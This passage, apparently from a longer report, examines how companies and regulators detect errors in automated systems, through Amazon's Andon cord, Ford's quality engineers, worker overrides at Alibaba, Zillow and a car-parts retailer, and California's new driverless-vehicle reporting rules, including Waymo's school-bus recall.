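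A right to reach a person helps only if that person has the power to fix the problem. Moffatt reached Air Canada's staff by email, and they refused the refund. Article 9 of the Spanish law requires companies to share information between customer service and other departments and to coordinate them, which could help reports reach the people who maintain a bot. But the article doesn't say how repeated complaints should lead to a change. The law also requires yearly outside audits, according to *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a summary by the certification company Kiwa. If auditors check only waiting times and procedures, they could approve a service that quickly gives wrong answers.

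US senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell customers at the start of a conversation if they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Disclosure would have helped the Cursor user, who had no reason to suspect that Sam was a bot.

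Industry analysts warned that the bill could create more problems than it solved (Mitchell, 2025, *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*). One weakness is that it combines access to a person with protection for American jobs. Employers that move call centres abroad would become ineligible for federal grants and guaranteed loans (U.S. Congress, 2025, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). An agent in Manila can notice a billing fault just as well as one in Phoenix, so the location rule adds cost without making errors easier to find.

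The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists no action since. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

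## Returned goods and product faults at Amazon and Ford

A customer can tell an agent or a bot that a kettle leaks, but someone usually has to examine the kettle to find out why. A refund record contains a date, a price and perhaps a reason the customer picked from a menu. If the seal is cracked, an engineer can often tell whether the crack came from the factory or from a fall. If the seal came from a bad batch, other kettles with seals from that batch will probably leak too.

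CNN had a University of Maryland laboratory test two damaged products from AmazonBasics, one of Amazon's own brands. One was a microwave that a customer said had caught fire. The researchers found that the design of a panel over the heating device could cause a fire, a risk for anyone who owns a microwave with the same panel. The other, a USB cord, was too burned for them to work out what had gone wrong. Many other customers had thrown their faulty devices away or sent them back at Amazon's request, which meant Amazon could examine the returned ones.

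### Amazon's Andon cord

In a Toyota factory, a worker who notices a fault can pull an Andon cord to stop the assembly line. This is stop authority, the power of front-line staff to halt a product or process when a fault appears. Marc Onetto, then Amazon's head of operations, brought the idea to its customer service centres soon after he arrived in 2007. In McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce*, he explained that when a customer reports a defect that others have already reported, the agent can take the product off the website until Amazon fixes the problem. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, mentioned "our customer service Andon Cord" in his April 2013 letter to shareholders, published in Amazon's *Annual Report*.

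Baudin (2014), in *When Toyota met e-commerce*, called the comparison with Toyota far-fetched because a factory worker pulls the cord at the first sign of trouble, while an Amazon agent waits for repeated complaints. He has a point, since at least two customers have received a faulty product by the time the agent acts. But the agent can't see the product, and waiting for a second report prevents one customer's mistake from stopping sales.

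In a 2021 talk, published in the Lean Enterprise Institute's *How Lean Thinking and Practice, Grounded in Purpose, Helped Drive Amazon’s Success*, Onetto said that a computer warns the agent when a complaint matches an earlier one. The agent can then press a button to stop sales without asking permission. Onetto and the head of retail met every week to review products that had been off sale for more than two weeks.

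In one case, a customer who had ordered headphones received a hard drive. It was the second such complaint, so the agent stopped sales and Amazon took the stock out of its warehouse to check it. A factory that made both products had put the headphones' code on the hard drives, so warehouse staff who scanned the code could not tell that they were sending the wrong item. Amazon might have blamed careless packing if it had seen only the refund records.

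Onetto wrote that when agents pulled the cord, the defect was real 98% of the time. Agents therefore raised few false alarms, but they may still have missed most faulty products. Suppose they stop 1,000 products and 980 are faulty. If 10,000 faulty products are on sale, the agents have caught fewer than 10% of them. A 98% success rate could even mean that agents are too reluctant to pull the cord. An unnecessary stop may lose Amazon a few days of sales, while a missed fault may injure someone, so Amazon might do better with more stops, even if more of them are false alarms.

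### Software that pulls the cord

Amazon's software can now stop sales without an agent. Amazon says in an undated job ad for a *Sr. Manager, Program Management, WorldWide Andon Cord* that agents can pull products "in addition to statistical and machine learning-based automated pulls".

Amazon is also automating the investigation that follows. *Sr. Product Manager* (2026), a job ad Amazon posted in May, describes a role working on ARCADE, an AI system that supports the Andon cord. The job includes building tools that automatically investigate customers' problems, find the causes and assign each defect to the right team. Another Amazon ad describes tools based on language models that confirm causes "without human intervention". Job ads mix working systems with ambitions, so they are weak evidence of how much Amazon has automated. They also don't give the share of stops that come from software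 or how often the software is right.

Amazon monitors about 70 million pieces of feedback a week, according to its vice president responsible for product safety (Oommen, 2024, *Product Safety Keynote ICPHSO 2024*). In 2023 the company gave every product page a link for reporting problems. It also photographs goods in its warehouses and uses software to look for damage and expired dates.

Software can search customers' reports, including chat transcripts, for similar complaints. But it depends on what customers say, and a customer who gets an instant refund from a bot may never explain what went wrong. If an appliance was smoking, a human agent might ask whether the smoke came from the plug or the motor. Amazon could program a bot to ask the same question, but the conversation would take longer.

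### Refunds that let the customer keep the item

Retailers sometimes refund a cheap item and let the customer keep it, because taking it back would cost more than the item is worth. Suppose a shop refunds 1,000 lamps. Each return would cost the shop $8 in postage and handling, and it could resell each lamp for an average of $3. Letting customers keep the lamps saves the shop $5 per lamp, or $5,000 in total, and spares customers a trip to the post office.

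The shop then has no lamps to inspect. It could get some, and still keep most of the saving, by asking for a random sample back. If 10% of the refunded lamps have the same wiring fault, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance. Taking back 50 lamps would use up $250 of the $5,000 saving, plus the cost of inspecting them. The shop would have to ask before customers threw the lamps away, and the sample would be less reliable if many customers refused.

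Return rates and return codes can replace some of this information. Amazon puts a "frequently returned" badge on some products and warns sellers whose products are close to getting one, as News_Amazon announced in *Track and prevent product return badges*. A high return rate is a good reason to inspect a product, but it doesn't identify a fault, since some people return Christmas decorations after using them. Return codes narrow down the reason, but a customer may select "defective" because of a flat battery, or because that answer makes the return free.

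Photos are more informative when a fault is visible from outside. Amazon compares complaints with its warehouse photos using a model that can interpret both text and images. In an example from Chain Store Age's *Amazon AI initiative tackles defective products*, a customer orders twin-size sheets and receives king-size ones. The system finds the photo of that item and checks whether the label reads "king" or "twin".

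The same check could have missed the mislabelled hard drives, because the code on the box matched the order. A customer's photo of the hard drive would have revealed the mix-up, but not how many other boxes had the wrong code. A photo of a burned microwave shows the damage, but probably not the flaw in the panel. Amazon also uses X-rays to compare a product's internal parts with technical drawings, but Oommen said it does this when it has already detected signs of risk.

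### The case of the 400,000 hazardous products

Some dangerous products give customers no reason to complain or return them. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission found Amazon legally responsible for recalling more than 400,000 products. According to the National Law Review, the products were faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability standards. Other companies sold them through Fulfillment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships sellers' goods.

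These products can seem fine until there is an emergency, because the hairdryer still dries hair, the pyjamas fit, and the carbon monoxide detector is silent, as it should be when there is no gas. Neither agents nor software that reads 70 million pieces of feedback would get much warning of such faults, so someone has to test the products.

An administrative judge had already ordered Amazon to stop selling the products, warn buyers and send the CPSC monthly progress reports, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Buyers would get a refund only after verifying that they had destroyed the product. Amazon appealed parts of the ruling to the Commission, including the requirements to notify and refund buyers.

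Destroying the products makes sense when the hazard is already known, because it prevents anyone from using or reselling them. Another 1,000 returned hairdryers would add little to what the CPSC knew about the missing protection. But when the cause of a fault is still uncertain, destroying the product also destroys the best evidence of the cause.

Proof of destruction lets the company count the dangerous products that have been destroyed, but the number is likely to be low. Oommen cited CPSC data showing that consumers take up a recall's remedy only 6% of the time on average. At that rate, owners of about 24,000 of the 400,000 products would respond, leaving about 376,000 unaccounted for. Amazon emails buyers directly, which should work better than a poster in a shop, though Oommen did not say how much better.

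Amazon can also dispose of unsold stock that has been recalled. Its *Product safety alerts, recalls, stop sales, and market withdrawal policy for sellers* normally gives sellers 30 days to remove the goods from its warehouses first. To offer the product again, a seller must supply any applicable test reports and a letter from the manufacturer briefly explaining the reason for the recall. Manufacturers usually know their products best, but they have a reason to play down the fault.

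According to CBS News, Amazon did not dispute that the 400,000 products were hazardous. It argued that it was a logistics provider, not a distributor, and that the CPSC could order recalls only from manufacturers, distributors and retailers. The CPSC issued its final order in January 2025. Amazon sued on 14 March and also argued that the agency's structure was unconstitutional.

Amazon delivers hairdryers and also runs the website where customers buy them, so it can contact those customers about a recall. Few people would expect a parcel carrier to recall a hairdryer it had only delivered. If only the seller were responsible, a recall could fail because the seller had gone out of business or could not reach the buyers.

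A federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC without a trial on 24 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon responded that it was committed to removing unsafe or recalled products from its platform. The ruling came more than two years after the CPSC's first order, and any of the products still in people's homes remained just as dangerous during that time.

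### Ford's experienced engineers

Carmakers can find some faults before there is a product to return. In June 2026 Ford revealed that it had brought in 350 experienced engineers after its automated quality tools fell short. It did so over three years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford told Motor1 that the total includes internal promotions as well as new hires.

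*Ford Just Learned AI Isn't Better* (Anderson) quotes Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, as saying the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems". Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had wrongly believed it could swap in AI and still make a high-quality product. He explained that experienced staff had left before their knowledge reached the systems meant to replace them (The Next Web, 2026). The systems therefore lacked knowledge that might have helped them recognise a bad design.

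The engineers now run compulsory weekly reviews to check designs for parts that could fail, before those designs reach a factory. They also train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools, so an engineer who spots a weakness the software missed can help correct both the design and the software.

Warranty claims arrive much later. Suppose Ford builds 4,000 cars a week with a hose that starts to leak after six months of driving, and needs another two months of claims to notice a pattern. By then it has built about 140,000 cars with the bad hose. If an engineer had objected at a design review, Ford would have had to redesign only the hose.

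But a warranty claim comes from a car that has gone wrong, while an engineer's objection is a prediction that may be mistaken. Design reviews also take up the time of highly paid staff, and the faults they prevent leave no warranty claims to count.

Ford's recalls still reflect older decisions. Rogelberg reported that they were costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and in July 2025 Ford broke the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year. Galhotra called warranty and material costs a lagging measure. He expected recalls to fall as newer vehicles replaced older ones, but could not say when. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said warranty and recall costs were already coming down.

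In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in the Initial Quality Study by the research firm J.D. Power, up from tenth a year earlier. The study covers only the first 90 days of ownership, according to ArcaMax, so it would miss a hose that starts leaking after six months. Ford can therefore top the ranking while still recalling large numbers of older cars.

The engineers deserve only part of the credit for the ranking. Ford told Bussewitz that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains" alongside its teams' expertise. The company uses more than 1,000 cameras, many of them ordinary smartphones, to check details such as hose and electrical connections in 33 factories. When the software finds a problem, it alerts a worker, who can fix it before the part moves down the line. An owner could easily notice a loose connection within 90 days, so the cameras may have helped the ranking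 considerably. A better design can take years to reach customers, although engineers who joined three years ago may have influenced current models.

Farley gave most of the credit to "old-fashioned hard work". A company's rank also depends on how well its rivals do. Ford could estimate the cameras' contribution by comparing factories that build the same model but installed the cameras at different times, since a design review would affect all the factories equally.

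## Overrides in warehouses, shops and Zillow's home buying

Workers in warehouses and shops get instructions from software on which box to use or how much stock to order, and they can disagree with these many times a day. A worker who overrides an instruction may have information that the software lacks, or may be making a mistake. Field studies have found both, sometimes in the same workplace.

### Larger boxes at Alibaba

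In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, packers receive software instructions on which box to use for each order and in what sequence to pack the items, designed to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

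The researchers identified two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes packers had more information than the algorithm and found a better solution. A packer might see that a fragile vase needed extra padding. Other times they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly, such as fitting eight items into a box in the only arrangement that works.

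The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make packers obey the original ones. To test the new version, they randomly assigned orders either to it or to Alibaba's original algorithm.

Among the packages that the model had picked out, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, the new algorithm is very likely the cause. The improvement is modest, since a packer who takes a minute per package would save less than three seconds on each, though that adds up over millions of packages.

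The researchers could predict packers' choices only because packers had been free to make them, though a manager might reasonably have tried to forbid the overrides because they slowed packing on average.

### Stock orders at a car-parts retailer

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured the effect of overrides on profit in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The experiment took place at a car parts retailer whose software recommended stock orders. Merchants, the employees responsible for ranges of products, could override these recommendations.

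Overrides reduced profit by nearly 6% on average, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products.

A likely reason is that software forecasts demand from past sales, and a new part has few of them. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when a certain part wears out. That kind of judgment adds less for a part with ten years of steady sales. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, reports a similar pattern. Managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding them when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain, but their overrides could make forecasts worse when the managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

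In an invented example, merchants make 1,000 overrides. The 200 for new parts gain $30 each, and the 800 for older parts lose $15 each.

| Policy | New parts | Older parts | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every override | +$6,000 | −$12,000 | −$6,000 |
| Ban overrides | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Allow overrides for new parts only | +$6,000 | $0 | +$6,000 |

A retailer that looked only at the average would ban overrides and give up the $6,000 gain on new parts. After the ban, it would have no new overrides that could reveal its mistake. The rule in the bottom row is still crude, because a merchant who hears that a rival supplier's factory has burned down has good reason to order more of an old part. The retailer could allow such exceptions if the merchant gives a specific reason.

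Some overrides follow a pattern that local knowledge can't easily explain. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports another field experiment, in which store managers constantly put off ordering when the software recommended it and rushed to order when it did not. The researchers attributed this to behavioural biases.

Average profit on ordinary orders is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that unsupervised pricing software once priced a textbook at $23 million, and in another case priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost any shop assistant would have questioned those prices. A retailer may want to keep overrides for such cases even if they lose it a little money each month.

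### Delivery drivers' routes as training data

Amazon's software plans a route for each delivery van, but drivers often change it. They may do so to get a good parking spot or to avoid a narrow street or slow traffic, according to *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023). Route planners find it hard to put drivers' knowledge of such things into a formula.

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition based on these departures. They released routes that experienced drivers had taken and asked researchers to predict the order in which a driver would visit a new set of stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model. The organisers scored each model by how closely its predictions matched the drivers' actual sequences on 3,072 routes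 that the teams had not seen.

*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that drivers tend to group their stops by zone, even when another route would take less time. The study expresses such habits as rules that a planner can read and judge. These rules predicted unseen routes better than models that had learned only the cost of travel between pairs of stops.

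*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) notes that Amazon did not release the routes its software had originally planned. The teams therefore could not tell which parts of a route came from the software and which from the driver. To learn from an override, a company has to keep a record of both the recommendation and what the worker did instead.

A route can also match the driver's without being a good one. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the competition ignored the route's total cost, which delivery companies want to minimise. If drivers habitually take a needless detour, a model that copies them perfectly will plan the detour too.

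### Amazon's staffing software in 2026

Amazon now wants fewer overrides in its warehouses. Its staffing software recommends where to move workers as the number of packages changes. Managers have repeatedly overridden, disabled or bypassed it, according to internal documents and messages seen by Business Insider and summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026).

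Managers said the software overreacted to brief slowdowns. Some complained that it took workers away from urgent areas or left packages circulating through the building, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. One asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavy worker was much better at a task than a small, older one who could not reach as high.

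These are plausible examples of information the software lacks. But BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers also distrusted recommendations that might leave their own areas short of people, and found "loopholes" to add staff hours. A manager responsible for one area has a reason to keep spare workers there even if another area needs them more.

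BGR also reports that the constant overrides seemed to make the software harder to improve. This is another case of selective observation, because Amazon can compare the software's recommendations with the managers' alternatives only if managers sometimes follow the software and sometimes override it.

Amazon's plans made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026 and set targets for fewer manual interventions. If overrides then fall, that will show that enforcement worked, but not that the recommendations improved. Managers may also find less visible ways around the system, and workers who secretly dodge an instruction are unlikely to record why. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) examines how Amazon warehouse workers respond to algorithmic management, including by resisting it, and draws on 16 interviews and workers' online discussions.

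### Zillow's price add-ons

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm to help set the price it paid for each home, then made repairs and resold it. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that more than 100 pricing analysts checked the algorithm's figures against sales of similar homes (Parker and Putzier, 2021, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*). The checks reduced the risk of paying too much, but made it harder to buy and sell homes quickly and cheaply.

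On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that summer for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The announcement did not mention any dispute with the analysts.

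Unnamed employees told Parker and Putzier that Zillow had fallen behind its home-buying target in the spring and started a plan called Project Ketchup to catch up. They said the company programmed its system to add money automatically to the prices that analysts had approved, and that one add-on could raise an offer by as much as 7%. Analysts found that the system routinely overruled them.

In their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), investors who sued Zillow cited a former analyst who said the system added amounts to his prices. He said he could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet, but not these add-ons. He recalled pricing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. By his account, the add-ons affected about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

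The same man said that analysts complained to the machine-learning team in a chat channel, and that the team insisted the system was working as it should. Another former employee believed that a separate pricing team set the add-ons. If so, the analysts reported the problem to people who may have had no power to fix it. The analyst's manager never followed up on his warning either.

In these accounts, managers decided to pay more than either the algorithm or the analysts recommended, so the algorithm had not escaped human control. The add-on was itself a large override, which the software applied automatically and the analysts could no longer undo.

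The complaint presents only the investors' side. In *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed the unnamed employees' statements because the complaint described their jobs and experience in enough detail. The ruling did not establish that they were true. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026). If the court approves the deal, there will be no trial to test what the employees said.

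Some of the anonymous figures are hard to reconcile with the company's, which is a reason to treat them with caution. One employee in southern California said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, according to Inman (2021). Barton told shareholders that of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home, 10% sold it to Zillow. The employee may have been describing one region in one busy period.

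### Whether the housing market was to blame

Zillow said the market had changed too fast to predict. A spokesman told CNN Business that the difficulty was forecasting prices three to six months ahead. The market did slow down. For homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number sold fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by the autumn, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021).

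Zillow also had a good reason to raise its offers in the spring. It aimed to make no more than 2% on each home, but its average profit in the second quarter was almost 6%. Its offers had been too low for that target, so analysts who objected to any increase at that point would have been wrong.

A simplified example, ignoring repairs and fees, shows how the add-ons and the market could have combined. The algorithm and the analysts price a home at $400,000. Zillow can resell it for $424,000 if the market keeps rising, but for only $400,000 if the market stalls.

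| Add-on | Price Zillow pays | Result if the market rises | Result if the market stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 6.0% profit | 0% |
| 4% | $416,000 | 1.9% profit | 3.8% loss |
| 7% | $428,000 | 0.9% loss | 6.5% loss |

A 4% add-on would have met Zillow's target in a rising market. A stalled market alone would have wiped out the profit without causing a loss. Together, the add-on and the stalled market would have produced a loss close to the 5% to 7% per home that Zillow expected by the autumn.

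Zillow's competitors faced the same market. In Phoenix, the median price Zillow paid rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, according to an analysis that Parker and Putzier cite. By then competitors had begun to buy fewer homes and lower their prices, while Zillow was paying $65,000 more than the median home price. Zillow may have been buying larger homes, which would explain some of the difference. Its two main rivals also reported net losses for the third quarter but stayed in business.

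Zillow had also bought 9,680 homes in that quarter, up from about 3,800 in the one before. It hired 2,500 people in the first nine months of the year, but BloombergQuint reported that they and the renovation contractors still could not resell homes quickly enough. The longer Zillow held a home, the more it stood to lose if prices fell. Zillow's decisions to pay more and buy faster probably made its losses from the slowdown much larger.

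### Recording an override without carrying it out

Zillow could have learned from its analysts even while it paid more than they advised. For every home, it could have saved the algorithm's price, the analyst's price and the final offer, then compared all three with the resale price. In the spring, the comparison would probably have favoured higher offers. The comparison would have begun to favour the analysts as the market slowed, though with a delay, because homes take weeks or months to sell.

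The former analyst said Zillow asked him to review homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and that he always concluded they would have sold at his price. He may have been right, but Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a reason to reach that conclusion. The reviews also left out homes that had sold quickly, including any he had priced too low.

Zillow could even see the sale prices of homes it did not buy. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. This suggested that the refused offers were accurate, but owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow needed to check accepted offers separately.

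Other companies can use the same method. The worker enters an alternative and a short reason before anyone knows the outcome, the company follows the software, and it later checks which choice would have done better. Suppose the software orders 50 car batteries for the month and a merchant would have ordered 80. If the shop sells 35, the software was closer. If the shop sells all 50 in the first week, it knows that 50 was too few but not whether 80 would have been right.

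When the result depends on what the company does, the company has to carry out some overrides to learn whether they work, and it can choose them at random. In the car-parts example, 1,000 overrides lost $6 each on average. Carrying out a random 100 would cost about $600 instead of $6,000, and the retailer could compare their results with those of the other 900. Only about 20 of the 100 would involve new parts, so the retailer might need to include more of those, or run the test for longer, before drawing a conclusion.

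Recording disagreement takes workers' time, and they will probably stop doing it if nobody uses what they write. A company can help by keeping the form short. It should not rely on recorded disagreement where waiting is dangerous. When a safety driver brakes or an agent halts sales of an appliance that gives off smoke, the override has to take effect at once.

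## Driverless vehicles after the safety driver leaves

Companies usually test self-driving cars with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. This takeover is called a disengagement. Like a warehouse worker's override, it stops the error and leaves a record, because the company logs where the car was and why the driver stepped in.

When the company removes the driver, these takeovers fall to zero, however well or badly the car drives. Software can still detect some of its own failures. In an early Google report, 272 of 341 disengagements involved a failure of the technology, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Drivers started the other 69 for safety reasons. A driverless car could probably still log many of the 272, but no driver would be aboard to notice the problems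 behind the other 69.

### What California no longer counts

California used to require companies to publish their test miles and disengagements every year, but ranking companies by miles per disengagement can mislead. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles in central San Francisco, tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and reports 100 disengagements. Another drives the same distance on quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to wait and reports 10. The second company's ratio is ten times better, but its software may be worse. Such a ranking also rewards companies for telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

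Companies had a lot of leeway in what they included in their disengagement reports, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies also had to file these reports only for vehicles with a testing permit, not for those with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

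On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules that abolished the reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV argued that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the new rules for test vehicles, and a second *Order to Adopt* covers vehicles in commercial service.

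| What companies must report | Test vehicles | Vehicles in commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly, if a safety driver is aboard | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to drive |
| Immobilisations of driverless vehicles | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Yes | No |

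An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it. The company must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so the total excludes sharp braking by a test car on a 25 mph street outside a school.

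A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the software from driving reliably. Companies must report every takeover that follows one, even if a simulation suggests that the car would not have crashed. But if a safety driver brakes because working software is about to break a traffic law, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule covered any takeover needed for safety. California will therefore get better figures on malfunctions but may receive fewer reports of bad decisions by working software.

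The DMV also opened the roads to driverless trucks weighing over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which it had previously banned. To get a deployment permit, a truck company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, with at least 100,000 miles of each stage in California. Cars need only 50,000 miles per stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driverless trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. They may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations.

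A fleet that drove half a million miles without a serious crash could still have a true rate as high as one every 170,000 miles or so, at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Takeovers are much more common than serious crashes, so a company can learn more from them while its drivers are still aboard.

### The signals that remain

Once a car drives alone, its operator and regulators depend on other error signals.

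| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash report | Collisions | Dangerous or illegal driving that causes no crash |
| Request for remote assistance | Situations that the software recognises as difficult | Confident mistakes by the software, and wrong answers from the assistant |
| Vehicle sensors | Most of what happens around the car, if someone searches the recordings | Errors that nobody has thought to search for |
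| Police notice | Traffic violations that an officer sees | Violations with no officer nearby |
| Passenger complaint | Frightening rides and bad places to get out | Empty trips, and errors the passenger doesn't notice |
| Report from another road user | Blocked streets and near misses | Incidents without witnesses, or that witnesses don't think worth a call |

Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and they reported 927 in the year before the California Assembly's hearing in June 2026. These reports can reach the regulator quickly. On 23 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

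Crash reports depend on the company's honesty, because it holds the recordings. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit a pedestrian in California whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging. California now requires companies to preserve sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash. That minimum would not have covered the dragging, which happened after the crash, but the DMV can ask for more.

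A remote assistant advises the car from an office but does not drive it. The car's requests for help give the company a useful list of situations that its software has trouble handling. But as with Commonwealth Bank's chatbot, staff can help only when the system detects that it needs them.

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them, so on nearly half of those miles no passenger was there to notice an error and complain.

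Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty, and police need not send the DMV their own copy. The DMV therefore relies on the company to pass on complaints about its own cars.

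Other road users report only a fraction of what goes wrong. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The city's dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, about once for every 50 stops, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The DMV used to learn of stuck cars from social media and the news, but the new immobilisation reports should give it a count.

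### School buses in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed that one incident and none reported by the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had probably been similar incidents.

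The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its buses, whose cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the cameras had recorded 12 violations by October. On 29 October the district asked Waymo to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

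Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on. No part had broken, so a check for malfunctions would probably have found nothing.

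A safety driver who saw the stop arm could have braked, but the situation might never have come up in a short test. The Austin district was recording 1.5 violations a week while Waymo's whole fleet drove two million miles each week, or one recorded violation for every 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a 500,000-mile test has about a 70% chance of finding no violations. The true rate was probably higher, since not every bus has a camera. A test that sent cars past school buses on purpose would find the fault much sooner.

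Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October, the day after the district's letter, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. Later that month the district wrote again. It had counted 19 violations by then, including five since Waymo wrote to reassure it on 5 November (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). These five don't prove that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it for much of that time.

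The district also wanted Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's letter in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and asked whether the company would stop driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

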